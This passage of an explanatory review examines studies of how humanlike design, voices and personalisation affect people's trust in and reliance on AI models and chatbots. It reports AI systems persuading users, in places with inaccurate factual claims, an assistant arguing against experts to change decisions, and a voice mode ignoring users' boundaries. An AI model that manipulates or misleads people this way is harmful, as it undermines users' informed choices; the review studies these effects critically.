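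Another problem with the Japanese result is that people in Japan, like those in Egypt and India, did not find the most humanlike version significantly more human than the least humanlike one. It is therefore hard to argue that Japanese participants disliked the chatbot's humanness. They may simply have disliked emojis and slang.

*Bridging the trust gap*, an earlier meta-analysis of chatbot research, found a different cultural pattern, with anthropomorphism influencing trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less in more individualistic countries. But dividing cultures into East and West may be too crude. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, people in Japan and South Korea, like Americans and Germans, rated the chatbot as less humanlike than people in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria did. A company that tested a friendly assistant only on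 Americans could easily misjudge how well people elsewhere would receive it, but nobody can yet predict whether the company would overestimate or underestimate this.

### A financial adviser called David

People who see a machine as more human often trust it more, but that doesn't show that making it more humanlike would increase their trust. Two experiments from 2026 help separate these claims.

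In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot came in eight versions, which combined different names ("David" or "bot#156"), images (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer) and writing styles (friendly or machinelike). After it recommended an investment, participants rated how human it seemed and how much they trusted it. They rated *cognitive trust*, which concerns competence and reliability, separately from *affective trust*, which concerns warmth and goodwill.

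Writing style had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, but even that effect was small. On a seven-point scale, the friendly style scored 4.00 and the machinelike style 3.71. The photograph made slightly less difference, and the name made practically none. None of the eight versions earned significantly more trust of either kind than the others.

Yet people who thought the chatbot seemed more human also trusted it more, whichever version they had used. Perceived humanness had a correlation of 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that perceived humanness increases trust, and that the design affects trust indirectly by changing how human the chatbot seems.

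Their data neither establish this nor rule it out. The friendly style raised perceived humanness by 0.29 points, and each extra point went with about 0.40 points more affective trust. If humanness really causes trust, the friendly style should have raised affective trust by:

0.29 × 0.40 ≈ 0.12 points

That is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even with more than 1,200 participants, the experiment would miss a difference that small more often than detect it, so the lack of a measurable effect on trust doesn't refute the researchers' explanation. But even if they are right, switching to a friendly style would gain the company very little trust.

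### Why humanness and trust go together

The correlation may have other causes. Trust might have produced the impression of humanness, if people who were impressed by the investment advice then described the chatbot as natural and lifelike. Some people also rate everything generously, so they would give high ratings for both trust and humanness. Reani and colleagues measured both judgements with questionnaires after the conversation, so they can't tell which came first.

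Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, found that when people first encounter a humanlike robot, their judgements of its mind, morality and trustworthiness tend to arise together. Warmth may also explain some of the link between humanlike design and trust. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* describes an experiment in which people who saw a robot as warmer expected to trust it more. How human it seemed did not predict their trust once the researchers accounted for warmth.

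Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, examined what kind of trust goes with humanness. They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion about Covid vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. They varied how many functions the assistant displayed and whether it explained its output, but not how human it looked. Neither change reliably affected trust. Participants also rated the assistant's intelligence, humanness and the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues distinguished.

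People who thought the assistant was intelligent rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, and the link was strongest for ability. Among people who thought it was equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably higher on ability or integrity. For instance, they were more likely to agree that the assistant had their best interests in mind.

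If this pattern holds more widely, it is worrying, because benevolence is the hardest of the three for a user to check. The woman with hay fever can compare the speaker's claims about drowsiness with the leaflet in the box, but she can't look up whether the speaker recommended that brand for her sake.

The evidence is only correlational, though, and participants did not find the assistant very human, rating it 2.6 out of 7 on average. The evidence also conflicts with research summarised in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, in which long-term users of a voice assistant credited it with more integrity if they saw it as more human. Those users may have had time to judge whether the assistant did what it said it would, whereas Mao and colleagues' participants had only seen theirs comment on a single post.

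### Cues that people hardly notice

Simple cues meant to make a machine seem human don't always work. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley (2023) asked people to judge whether an imaginary nuclear reactor was safe or in danger, with help from an automated aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Some versions of the aid were designed to seem more human than others. These versions improved neither trust nor performance, but participants did not see them as more human either. The experiment therefore can't show what would have happened if people had seen the aid as more human.

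In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), 93 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with the help of software called SAM, which was right half the time. Some were shown SAM as a humanoid robot that other people had picked as the most competent and trustworthy of ten. Others saw only a camera lens. The average trust rating was 4.93 in both groups, and the robot's face did not help students tell good advice from bad.

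The students had also rated the robot and the lens as about equally human. Carter and colleagues then showed both pictures to 17 other people, who rated the robot as far more human than the lens. People apparently notice such differences only when they can compare two designs. Someone with a single assistant at home has no other design to compare it with, so an experiment in which people compare several faces may exaggerate how much a face matters in daily use.

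### Why reviews find a positive effect

Despite these null results, reviews of the field often find that humanlike design increases trust. *Talking body* describes two large meta-analyses. One combined 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found a medium-sized positive effect on perceptions of trust. The other, with about 11,000 participants, covered robots, chatbots and other AI used in customer service, and also found a positive effect. In healthcare, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found four articles on the subject, all reporting that humanlike traits increase patients' trust.

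Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Carter and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that the effects of humanlike design are inconsistent, often small and usually limited to what people say. In one investment game, players preferred partners with more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (2023) likewise reports that some measures of trust differed between human and robot partners, but people's behaviour did not.

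People can also be influenced by a robot that makes them uneasy. In two experiments for the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. Robots that look almost human often make people uneasy, but the robot's appearance had no effect on how far the statement misled them. Asking people whether they trust an almost-human robot could therefore understate its influence.

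However, the distinction between words and behaviour can't explain everything. An older meta-analysis of 25 studies, discussed by Carter and colleagues, found that adding a humanlike face accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in both people's trust ratings and their behaviour. Its authors suspected that even this small effect might come from participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

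The difference between robots and text doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either. The meta-analysis of customer service included chatbots and still found a positive effect. A robot's body does give designers more to work with than an emoji does, and people may respond to a nod differently than to a friendly sentence.

Perceived competence is a more promising explanation. Humanlike cues sometimes also suggest skill. Carter and colleagues mention a medical app that young people, but not older people, trusted more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor. The photograph showed both a human being and a doctor, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave their chatbot a name and a warmer manner, people neither saw it as more competent nor trusted it more. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis from Lund University, also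 concludes that people may base their trust more on an agent's performance than on its humanlike traits.

The stakes may also affect how much humanlike design increases trust. People with something to lose have more reason to look past a pleasant manner, but they may also want more reassurance, and de Visser and colleagues found that humanlike advisers had a larger advantage under uncertainty. The financial and reactor experiments dealt with serious subjects and still found no effect, but no one's savings were at risk and no real reactor was involved. Little of this evidence comes from people making decisions with serious consequences.

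The kind of evidence probably matters most. In Reani and colleagues' data, perceived humanness correlated strongly with trust, but the design had no detectable effect on trust. A review that pools such correlations with experimental results will find a positive average even if changing the design barely affects trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which separates the two, reports that experiments on humanlike cues mostly found either no effect or an effect only under certain conditions.

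Experience may weaken whatever effect there is. Carter and colleagues describe a study in which novices trusted robots with humanlike head movements more than robots without them, but only until they better understood what the robots could do. If that is typical, brief experiments record a first impression that wears off. But brief experiments could also underestimate the effect of modern chatbots. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) lists 14 humanlike behaviours, such as referring to feelings or to a relationship with the user, and notes that they often emerge only over several turns. A four-minute conversation about food may be too short for many of them to appear.

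The experiments suggest that a more humanlike design adds little or no trust when people first meet a text chatbot they know is an AI. An effect remains more plausible when the machine has a body, when a design cue suggests expertise, or when people use it for months.

### More conversation without more trust

A humanlike assistant can gain influence without gaining trust if people use it more. Suppose the woman with hay fever acts on one in five of her speaker's suggestions. If she hears ten a month, she acts on two. If a friendlier speaker draws her into more conversations and she hears fifteen, she acts on three. Her reliance has risen by half, although her trust has not changed. A company that tested the new design only with a trust questionnaire would miss this increase.

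Longer conversations also reveal more about the user. Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, report growing evidence that language models can infer people's traits from their writing and often write more persuasively than people do. Someone who chats with an assistant about her job and her bad nights tells it more about herself than she would by asking a brief question about antihistamines. The company could use what she reveals to give her better advice or to sell her more.

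Companies have a reason to make their assistants more humanlike even if trust stays the same, because many users want it. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used.

Knowing that the partner is a machine may limit how close people feel to it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people take part in written exchanges designed to build friendship. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only if the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants always knew that they were talking to an AI, which may be another reason why a warmer manner did not lead them to give it more money.

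The increase in engagement is modest and comes from a single short conversation. The warm version asked follow-up questions, which invite replies. The chatbot and its users both wrote more, and each probably encouraged the other. Users may have sent some of the extra messages out of politeness. Nobody has shown that a humanlike design would keep people talking for months, and in the three-week study that Heyselaar cites, people liked their chatbot less with each conversation.

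## What a voice adds

Most of the experiments on humanlike design used text or pictures, but the woman with hay fever heard her answer. Speech carries social information that text lacks, such as an accent and an apparent mood, and CASA suggests that this should strengthen her social response. A spoken answer also leaves out things a page would have shown her, such as other brands to compare, which would matter even if she had no social response to the speaker.

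### What people hear in a voice

A text chatbot need not have an age, a gender or a home town, but any voice sounds like a particular person's. People infer how trustworthy, dominant and competent a speaker is from a short sample of speech, as Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) note in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*. Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* that pitch, tone and speed affect how competent and reliable a talking machine seems. They also cite an experiment in which people felt more rapport with a machine that adjusted the rhythm of its speech to theirs as they talked.

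Accent can affect what people do with their money. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) describes an investment game in which people put more money into a system that spoke standard southern British English than into systems with regional accents, such as those of Liverpool and Birmingham. They did so only when the system paid good returns, so the accent does not seem to have made up for poor ones.

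All this makes it plausible that speech draws stronger social responses than text, but Reeves and Nass's participants were no more polite to a computer that spoke. Some later findings are hard to interpret because the voice came with other cues. In one experiment that Cohn and colleagues cite, people trusted a simulated self-driving car more when it had a recorded human voice, but that version also had a name, Iris.

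### What a spoken answer leaves out

If the woman had searched on her phone, she would probably have seen several antihistamines with their prices, and could have scanned the list in seconds. Hearing it read aloud might take a minute, so the speaker names one brand. She can ask for more, but only if it occurs to her that others are worth hearing about, and she then has to remember the first brand while she listens to the next.

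Missing information may also be easier to overlook in conversation than on a comparison page, where a missing price leaves a visible blank. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people chose restaurants with some of the information missing, and their choices depended partly on whether they got the rest as a conversation or as screenshots from the review site Yelp. That experiment did not test a voice assistant, so it shows only that the conversational format can matter.

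A spoken answer also has no links to click. This may be a small loss, since most people do not open the sources a text chatbot shows them. Biswas and Lin cite evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust when they support the answer only weakly. A listener loses one way of checking the answer, but also avoids false reassurance from citations she would not have read.

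Speech is also harder to recheck than text, because a listener who senses that something is wrong has to ask the speaker to repeat it, while a reader can go back a line. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tested whether this makes errors harder to notice. Across two experiments, 1,222 people judged short answers to questions such as what appendicitis is and how many people died on the Titanic. Some read the answers on what looked like a Wikipedia page, some watched ChatGPT type the same words, and some watched a video of Alexa speaking them.

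Half of the answers each participant rated contained errors, some of which people could spot without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it would not notice them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

In both experiments, people who heard the answers were worse at telling good ones from faulty ones than people who read them on the static page. They also found the answers more credible overall. Results for typed chat fell in between and were less consistent. In the first experiment, people told good answers from faulty ones significantly better in typed chat than by voice. In the second they did not, and they did significantly worse in typed chat than on the static page. Removing the brand names for some participants in the second experiment made no detectable difference.

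Anderl and colleagues think that listening and conversation each make errors harder to spot, which would explain why typed chat falls in the middle. Their data support the part about conversation better than the idea that a voice is especially social. People felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they used Alexa or ChatGPT than when they read the page, but this feeling was no stronger with Alexa than with ChatGPT, so the voice's added effect probably didn't come from a stronger sense of company. A simpler explanation is that listeners can't reread, although they did not report putting less mental effort into the task.

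The participants also rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than either kind of assistant, yet they found the same facts more credible when an assistant delivered them. A questionnaire about whether people trust Alexa would not have revealed this effect.

The experiments are limited mainly because participants watched someone else's questions being answered, on topics they had not chosen, and never had to act on what they heard. The woman in the kitchen asked her own question, so she may listen more carefully, but she is less likely than a participant to wonder whether the answer contains mistakes.

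### Hearing an answer that is also on the screen

A voice may make answers more believable even when the text stays on screen, so losing the text may not fully explain a voice's effect. Cohn and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model twenty set questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same answers on screen, and about half also heard a synthetic woman's voice read them aloud.

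People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more humanlike, though by less than one point on a scale that ran to 25. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. As in the experiments with Alexa, the voice affected belief in particular answers without raising general trust in their source.

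With so many people each rating twenty answers, even a very small difference would be statistically significant. The voice also raised ratings less for answers about medicines than for answers about health in general, so it may have had little effect on a question like the one about antihistamines. People who both heard and read an answer got it twice, which could have made it more familiar and so more believable, whether or not the voice seemed human.

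Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report the same effect among 1,530 American adults. Speech raised perceived accuracy across the generations, although the youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, trusted the answers less than older people did. Because the study has the same design as the earlier one and the samples may overlap, it is better evidence about age differences than about how reliable the effect is.

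### Voices that sound human and voices that sound happy

If speech builds trust by seeming human, a more human voice should build more trust. *Talking body* reports an experiment that tested this with about 800 people, who watched a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and spoke with one of four voices: a real man's, a modern AI-generated one, an older and more mechanical synthetic one, or the real man's voice distorted to sound robotic.

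Otto's voice affected how human it seemed more than its body did. Surprisingly, people rated the speaker as slightly more human than the robot. But neither voice nor body significantly affected trust, whether measured with questions designed for people (about competence, benevolence and integrity) or for technology (about functionality, helpfulness and reliability). Only the distorted voice, which some participants called unclear or unpleasant, seemed to reduce trust in Otto as a piece of technology. The researchers treated that voice as a flaw in the design and left it out of their main analysis.

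Otto always booked the holiday successfully, and trust was high throughout, typically 5 or 6 out of 7, so a better voice had little room to raise it. A voice might make more difference when something goes wrong. *Talking body* mentions an earlier experiment in which people rated a faulty talking robot about as trustworthy as one that worked perfectly, but trusted a silent robot less when it failed.

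*If your device could smile* (2020) tested whether a smiling voice affects how much people trust a virtual partner. Smiling changes the sound of speech, so listeners can hear it without seeing a face. Participants played repeated rounds of an investment game with a partner that either treated them fairly or exploited them. They trusted the partner more if it had a smiling voice, and this difference lasted as they saw more of its behaviour, even when it was exploiting them.

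People may still have responded to their losses, since their trust in a smiling cheat could have fallen a long way and stayed above their trust in an unsmiling one. But performance can't explain a difference in trust between two partners that behave equally badly, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only performance counts. In the accent experiment, by contrast, a prestigious voice helped only a partner that paid well. The result also differs from that of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game with text chatbots, where a warm manner did not lead people to send more. Cheerfulness may be more convincing when people can hear it, though the games also differed in other ways, including how many rounds people played.

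### Whether people act on spoken advice more readily

The investment game measured behaviour but did not compare speech with text, and the experiments that did compare them measured belief. To find out whether a voice increases reliance, researchers would have to give people the same advice, some of it bad, either aloud or on screen, and compare the weight of advice in the two conditions. There is little evidence on this question, although it is the one that matters most to someone buying medicine through a smart speaker.

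Research on persuasion suggests that the effect of a voice might be modest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation. The paper cautions that spoken conversation differs in many ways, but it also cites large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Video adds a face as well as a voice, so a voice alone might add no more than that, although watching a political message is not much like asking a question and getting a reply.

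### Voices like one's own, and voices one knows

People tend to like others who resemble them, and Nass and Lee found that listeners preferred a synthetic voice whose personality matched their own. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs. A company that could work out a customer's personality might therefore choose a voice to match it.

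More recent evidence is less encouraging for such a company. Hackney and colleagues suspected that the older artificial voices were caricatures of extraverts and introverts, so they cloned the voices of real people who had scored very high or very low on extraversion. They had 146 students listen to these voices reading a passage about job burnout. Students did not like a voice significantly more when its personality matched theirs. They preferred the extraverted woman to the introverted one and showed no clear preference between the two men. Listeners in an earlier study had not reliably heard a difference in extraversion between those two male voices, so the experiment may not have tested a match for about half the students. The researchers also asked about likeability and intelligence, but not directly about trust.

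A company could instead use a voice that the customer already knows. Celebrity voices had begun to appear on voice assistants by 2021, and cloning software can now reproduce a recognisable voice from a short recording. Kuch and colleagues tested whether people transfer their opinion of a real person to a machine with that person's voice. In the larger of their two studies, 65 people rated, from memory, an online content creator they followed. They then rated an animated character that spoke once with a clone of the creator's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's.

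If the familiar voice led participants to attribute the creator's qualities to the character, their ratings of the character should have moved closer to their ratings of the creator. Only ratings of extraversion moved significantly closer, while those of trust, likeability and competence did not. Because several traits were tested, the extraversion result could easily be chance. Participants often noticed the character's stiff face, and some said it did not suit the voice.

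The result eases the worry that anyone who clones a trusted voice also gains the trust people place in it. But participants judged whether the character was like the creator, not whether they would follow its advice. A smart speaker also has no face to clash with its voice. Kuch and colleagues mention earlier audio-only research in which familiar voices could still persuade listeners in emotional situations despite technical flaws.

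### Trust among people who own voice assistants

Laboratory sessions cannot show what happens when people live with a voice assistant. In *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) surveyed 500 British owners, about two-thirds of whom had Amazon's Alexa. They measured trust with 15 statements, including one that compared Alexa's information with a professional's. They measured closeness by adapting a scale that psychologists use for human relationships, with statements such as "I'd like to get to know Alexa better". They also asked how well 30 words, such as "friendly" and "mechanical", described the assistant.

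Few owners felt very close to Alexa. They mostly disagreed that they felt guilty about asking too much of it (a mean of 1.9 out of 7) and were close to neutral on whether they would get on with it if it were a person (4.3). But owners who felt closer to Alexa also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.58). Those who saw it as more human tended to trust it more (0.31) and feel closer to it (0.40).

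These figures fit several explanations. Feeling close to Alexa may lead people to trust it, as CASA would suggest, or people may grow fond of a device because it works well. Both the closeness and the trust could also come from something else, such as loneliness, a liking for gadgets or a habit of agreeing with survey questions. Seymour and Van Kleek surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell which came first, and they don't claim to know the cause.

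Trust in Amazon is one candidate for a common cause, since it correlated with both trust in Alexa (0.48) and closeness to it (0.50). Its contribution can be estimated from these figures. Among owners who trusted Amazon equally, the correlation between closeness and trust would be:

(0.58 − 0.48 × 0.50) ÷ √((1 − 0.48²) × (1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.45

Trust in the company could therefore account for part of the link, but most of it would remain.

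How long people had owned Alexa made no difference to trust or closeness, which counts against the idea that trust grows as a relationship with the device develops. Seymour and Van Kleek suggest that a pleasant manner may satisfy people from the first day, or that owners had already formed their trust through years of shopping with Amazon. Most purchases were also low-risk because Amazon accepted returns of anything bought by voice, though a refund helps less if someone has already taken the wrong medicine.

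Owners who trusted the assistant also tended to trust its maker, but people may not always have the maker in mind. Neuroscience News' *Hey, Alexa! Are You Trustworthy?* reports that people rated a device's competence and companionship very differently when they knew it came from Amazon, although it worked exactly as before. Ostrowski, one of the researchers, warns that using a human name as a device's wake word may obscure its connection to the company that receives the user's data.

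### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

The owners in that survey mostly had assistants built for short commands. ChatGPT's voice mode can hold an open-ended conversation, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of using it daily in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial was mainly about loneliness and dependence, and the researchers asked about trust only in a questionnaire at the end.

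People spent more time with the chatbot when it had a voice, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 with text. Part of that difference may be because listening is slower than reading. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those with text. The differences were at most 0.04 points on the four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 on the five-point dependence scale.

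These advantages disappeared with long daily use. At that level, people who had the neutral voice socialised less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use than text users did. In all three groups, those who used the chatbot longest were lonelier and more dependent on it. But people chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

Comparing people who spent equal time also slightly understates the harm from the voices. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer does harm, the comparison leaves out the harm the voice causes in this way. The trial also did not isolate the sound of the voice, because the instructions that made ChatGPT sound engaging or neutral changed what it said too.

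People disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice, perhaps because they could type in private, so speech does not always draw out more social behaviour. The engaging voice led to more small talk, while people asked the neutral voice for advice more often. Software classified about 14 per cent of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3 per cent for text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may have interrupted people.

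People who said at the end of the study that they trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it and used it more compulsively. Trust may have encouraged dependence, or people who had come to depend on the chatbot may have needed to believe they could trust it.

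## Whether personalisation increases trust and influence

A pleasant voice is the same for every customer, but an assistant can also use information about one customer, such as that the woman with hay fever drives for a living. She may then trust it more because the advice suits her better, which is a good reason, or because she feels that it knows her, which is a weaker one.

### Kinds of personalisation

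Researchers use "personalisation" to describe several practices. The simplest is addressing people by name, which makes a message feel familiar without adding to its content.

An assistant can also frame a message in terms of the user's work, interests or background. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) calls this *contextualisation*, a term from research on health communication. Explaining interest rates through football transfers, for example, may hold a football fan's attention and make the assistant seem less remote.

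An assistant can match a user's style by being terse or chatty when the user is. Like a voice matched to the listener's personality, this could build trust through resemblance. But Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on language models that imitated the speech of their own social group.

An assistant that remembers past conversations saves the user from repeating herself, and this can look like care. A friend who asks about someone's bad back a month later has usually been thinking about it, whereas an assistant only needs to have stored the fact.

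Finally, an assistant can infer a person's traits and choose what to say accordingly, for instance by stressing safety to someone who seems cautious. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT could shape people's attitudes and intentions by writing messages matched to their personality, politics or moral values. The messages covered consumer marketing, political appeals and health. Teeny and Matz have since argued that tailoring should work only when it targets traits that matter to the person, so someone who rarely thinks about her age won't care that a message fits it.

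Some of these practices change the advice, and others change only how it is presented. If the speaker recommends a different antihistamine because its user drives, the advice is better and deserves more trust. The speaker deserves no more trust if it recommends the same antihistamine to everybody and adds "as a driver, you'll appreciate this".

### What assistants remember

Commercial assistants mix several of these practices. According to Yazan and colleagues, users can tell ChatGPT and Claude about their occupation, interests or values, and both assistants also store memories about users and draw on them in their answers. Users may not know everything these memories contain, whereas they write the other information themselves. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that general-purpose assistants may gather sensitive information in this way, although they were not designed or tested for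 the responsibilities of long-term mental health support.

Many users want chatbots to remember more. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) notes that people who use mental health chatbots complain that replies are generic and that they have to start over each session. Some put a lot of work into prompts that make ChatGPT respond the way they want.

The same paper lists earlier research in which personalisation was associated with greater trust. Personalised health advice from an AI raised both cognitive and emotional trust, as did the perception that a recommendation agent was personalised. Some of this trust may be well founded, because health advice that considers a patient's condition should be better. The findings about *perceived* personalisation are harder to interpret, for the same reason as those about perceived humanness. People who already like an assistant's advice may be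 more likely to believe it was personalised.

### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data makes an AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side for about ten minutes, against another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

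Compared with people who debated an uninformed human, those who debated the informed GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view. For GPT-4 without the personal details, the odds were 22 per cent higher, which could easily be chance. It's tempting to conclude that the details made the difference, but that requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other:

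1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personalisation therefore seems to have raised the odds by about 49 per cent. But only 150 people faced each version, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. The original paper reported the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced that p-value to a calculation error and replaced it with 0.07. They now accept that the comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped.

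If personalisation does help, it may do so by changing which issues GPT-4 raises. Salvi and colleagues suspect this because GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the personal details. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same details, but they had only a few minutes to read them and decide how to use them.

### A test with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with enough participants to measure a small effect. In total, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 issues.

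The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on earlier conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political details. In the third method, a second model used all these data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, about twenty times as much. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points. Each additional factual claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less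 accurate.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be very small, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a small one. The debate format might explain some of the gap, since Salvi and colleagues' participants had to defend a side they may not have believed in. The kind of data probably doesn't explain it, because a person's own reasons for an opinion ought to be more useful to a persuader than her age and education, yet they added little.

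Some researchers may also have credited personalisation with effects it didn't have. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments on political persuasion in which Lin and colleagues identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When they ran a fourth experiment with a comparison group that received untailored answers, they found no significant difference.

### An assistant that argued against experts

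People usually have some opinion about politics before anyone tries to persuade them. Tailoring might have more influence on people who start without an opinion, like the woman with hay fever, who had none about antihistamine brands. Yazan and colleagues tested this with an invented decision.

The 407 British participants read about Harborview, a city at risk of flooding that was considering automatic barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

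The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with every participant and did not know what they had decided. It never openly recommended rejecting the budget, but it ended each answer by encouraging them to reconsider. Neither side had the right answer, because the researchers had made up both sets of opinions.

They varied two features of the assistant, tailoring and warmth. The tailored versions introduced their explanations with "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the participant's work, studies or hobby, and then used analogies from that field. The warm versions greeted participants, praised their questions and added emojis. Participants noticed both features. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tailored versions 5.63 for using their background, compared with 3.87 for the others, and the warm versions 5.41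 for warmth, compared with 4.49 for the neutral ones.

| Assistant | People | Fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection | Competent trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 102 | 11.5 points | 60% | 5.09 |
| Neutral, tailored | 103 | 4.4 points | 54% | 4.80 |
| Warm, untailored | 102 | 4.0 points | 58% | 4.87 |
| Warm, tailored | 100 | 8.2 points | 56% | 4.79 |

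The plain assistant, with neither tailoring nor warmth, reduced confidence in the experts most. After adjusting for participants' personality and experience with AI, Yazan and colleagues estimate that tailoring alone made the assistant 7.6 points less persuasive and warmth alone 7.7 points less. The assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one.

The researchers offer several explanations for this odd pattern, but did not test them. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. Praise and personal references may also have made people suspect that the assistant wanted something. Length can't explain the whole pattern, because tailoring lengthened the warm answers just as much without making them less persuasive. Perhaps a personal reference that seems natural from a chatty assistant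 seems strange from a formal one.

Alternatively, the pattern may be partly due to chance. Tailoring had no significant effect when averaged over the warm and neutral versions, and neither did warmth when averaged over the tailored and untailored versions. The way the two combined accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in how far confidence fell. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that this sort of tailoring is very persuasive, but weaker reason to think that it backfires.

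### Reliance without extra trust

The assistant's manner had even less effect on people's decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57 per cent rejected it after the conversation, and this share barely differed between versions of the assistant. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected the budget then approved it.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people readily defer to an AI over experts, even without personalisation. The imbalance between the two kinds of switch suggests that the assistant's arguments influenced people. But no participants heard those arguments from a person or reconsidered the decision without an assistant. The experts also had only a written report, while the assistant could answer questions and spoke last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, so experts who could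 reply might have kept more people's support. Participants also had no personal stake in whether Harborview flooded.

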